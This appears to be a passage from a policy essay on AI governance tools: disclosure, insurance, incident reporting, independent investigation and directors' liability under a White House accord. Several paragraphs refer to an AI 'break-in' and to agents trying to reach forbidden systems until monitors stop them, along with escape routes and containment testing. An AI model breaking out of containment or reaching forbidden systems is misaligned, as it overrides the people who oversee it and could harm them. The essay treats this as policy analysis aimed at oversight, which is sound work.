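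Openness does not always lead to more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010) that new claims fell by about a third and that the hospitals settled them faster. Other changes may have contributed, and patients who receive an apology and a fair offer differ from investors who learn that a company hid a dangerous model. The study still suggests that companies' lawyers may exaggerate the legal risk of disclosing problems.

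### When one tool strengthens another

Insurers can turn voluntary standards into practical requirements. In 1894 Chicago's fire insurers funded a small laboratory to test electrical equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, and its mark spread partly because insurers and building inspectors looked for it. AI insurers could similarly enforce a monitoring standard by refusing cover to companies that do not follow it, or by charging them more. Insurers often run simulations to estimate an AI system's error rate before they sell a policy, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. The tests also give the customer an early warning, which may be more useful than the policy.

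Incident reports could improve nearly every other tool. From the account of the break-in, an insurer can learn to ask whether monitoring covers internal tests, and stress testers can get a realistic escape route to try. A standards committee can add that route to the attacks that a containment system must withstand.

Reports need to include small failures, because large ones are too rare to learn from. With five developers like the one in the running example, a catastrophe would happen about once a century. If each developer also had a 2% yearly chance of a $100m warning accident, such an accident would happen about once every ten years. Insurers cannot set prices from so few events. They could learn more from cases where an agent tried to reach a forbidden system and a monitor stopped it, if companies recorded those cases consistently.

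Independent investigators also have to be able to check the reports. METR's investigation of the break-in depended on free access to OpenAI's models, and its analysis used a model from the same family as the attackers, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reproduced on a California state senator's website. A fee on developers could pay for this work and let investigators choose their own tools.

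### Directors' insurance and the White House accord

The White House accord has no penalties, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could help enforce it. Large companies buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when someone sues their leaders personally. According to Hindustan Times, Sacks argues that an insurer could in some circumstances deny this cover because of a safety problem reported internally under the accord.

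Suppose the outside auditor required by the accord warns the board committee that no monitors cover internal tests, and the directors do nothing. If the company left the warning out of its next insurance application, the insurer might later refuse to pay. The directors would then have to pay for their own defense, and that risk gives them a reason to fix the problem promptly.

Directors face lawsuits over safety. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety, and in 2021 the parties settled for $237.5m, which insurers paid. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a company generally cannot reimburse its directors for that kind of settlement, so insurance is their main protection. If OpenAI and Anthropic list on the stock market as planned, more shareholders could sue the companies'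 directors.

Sacks's idea would do much less for people injured by AI. Directors' policies usually exclude claims for bodily injury and property damage, and a shareholder suit compensates the company or its investors. Directors might also respond by asking for fewer written warnings, which would weaken the reporting that the accord is supposed to create. An insurer could reduce that danger by promising to keep covering directors who disclose a problem and fix it by an agreed date, and by refusing coverage only to boards that hid or ignored a warning.
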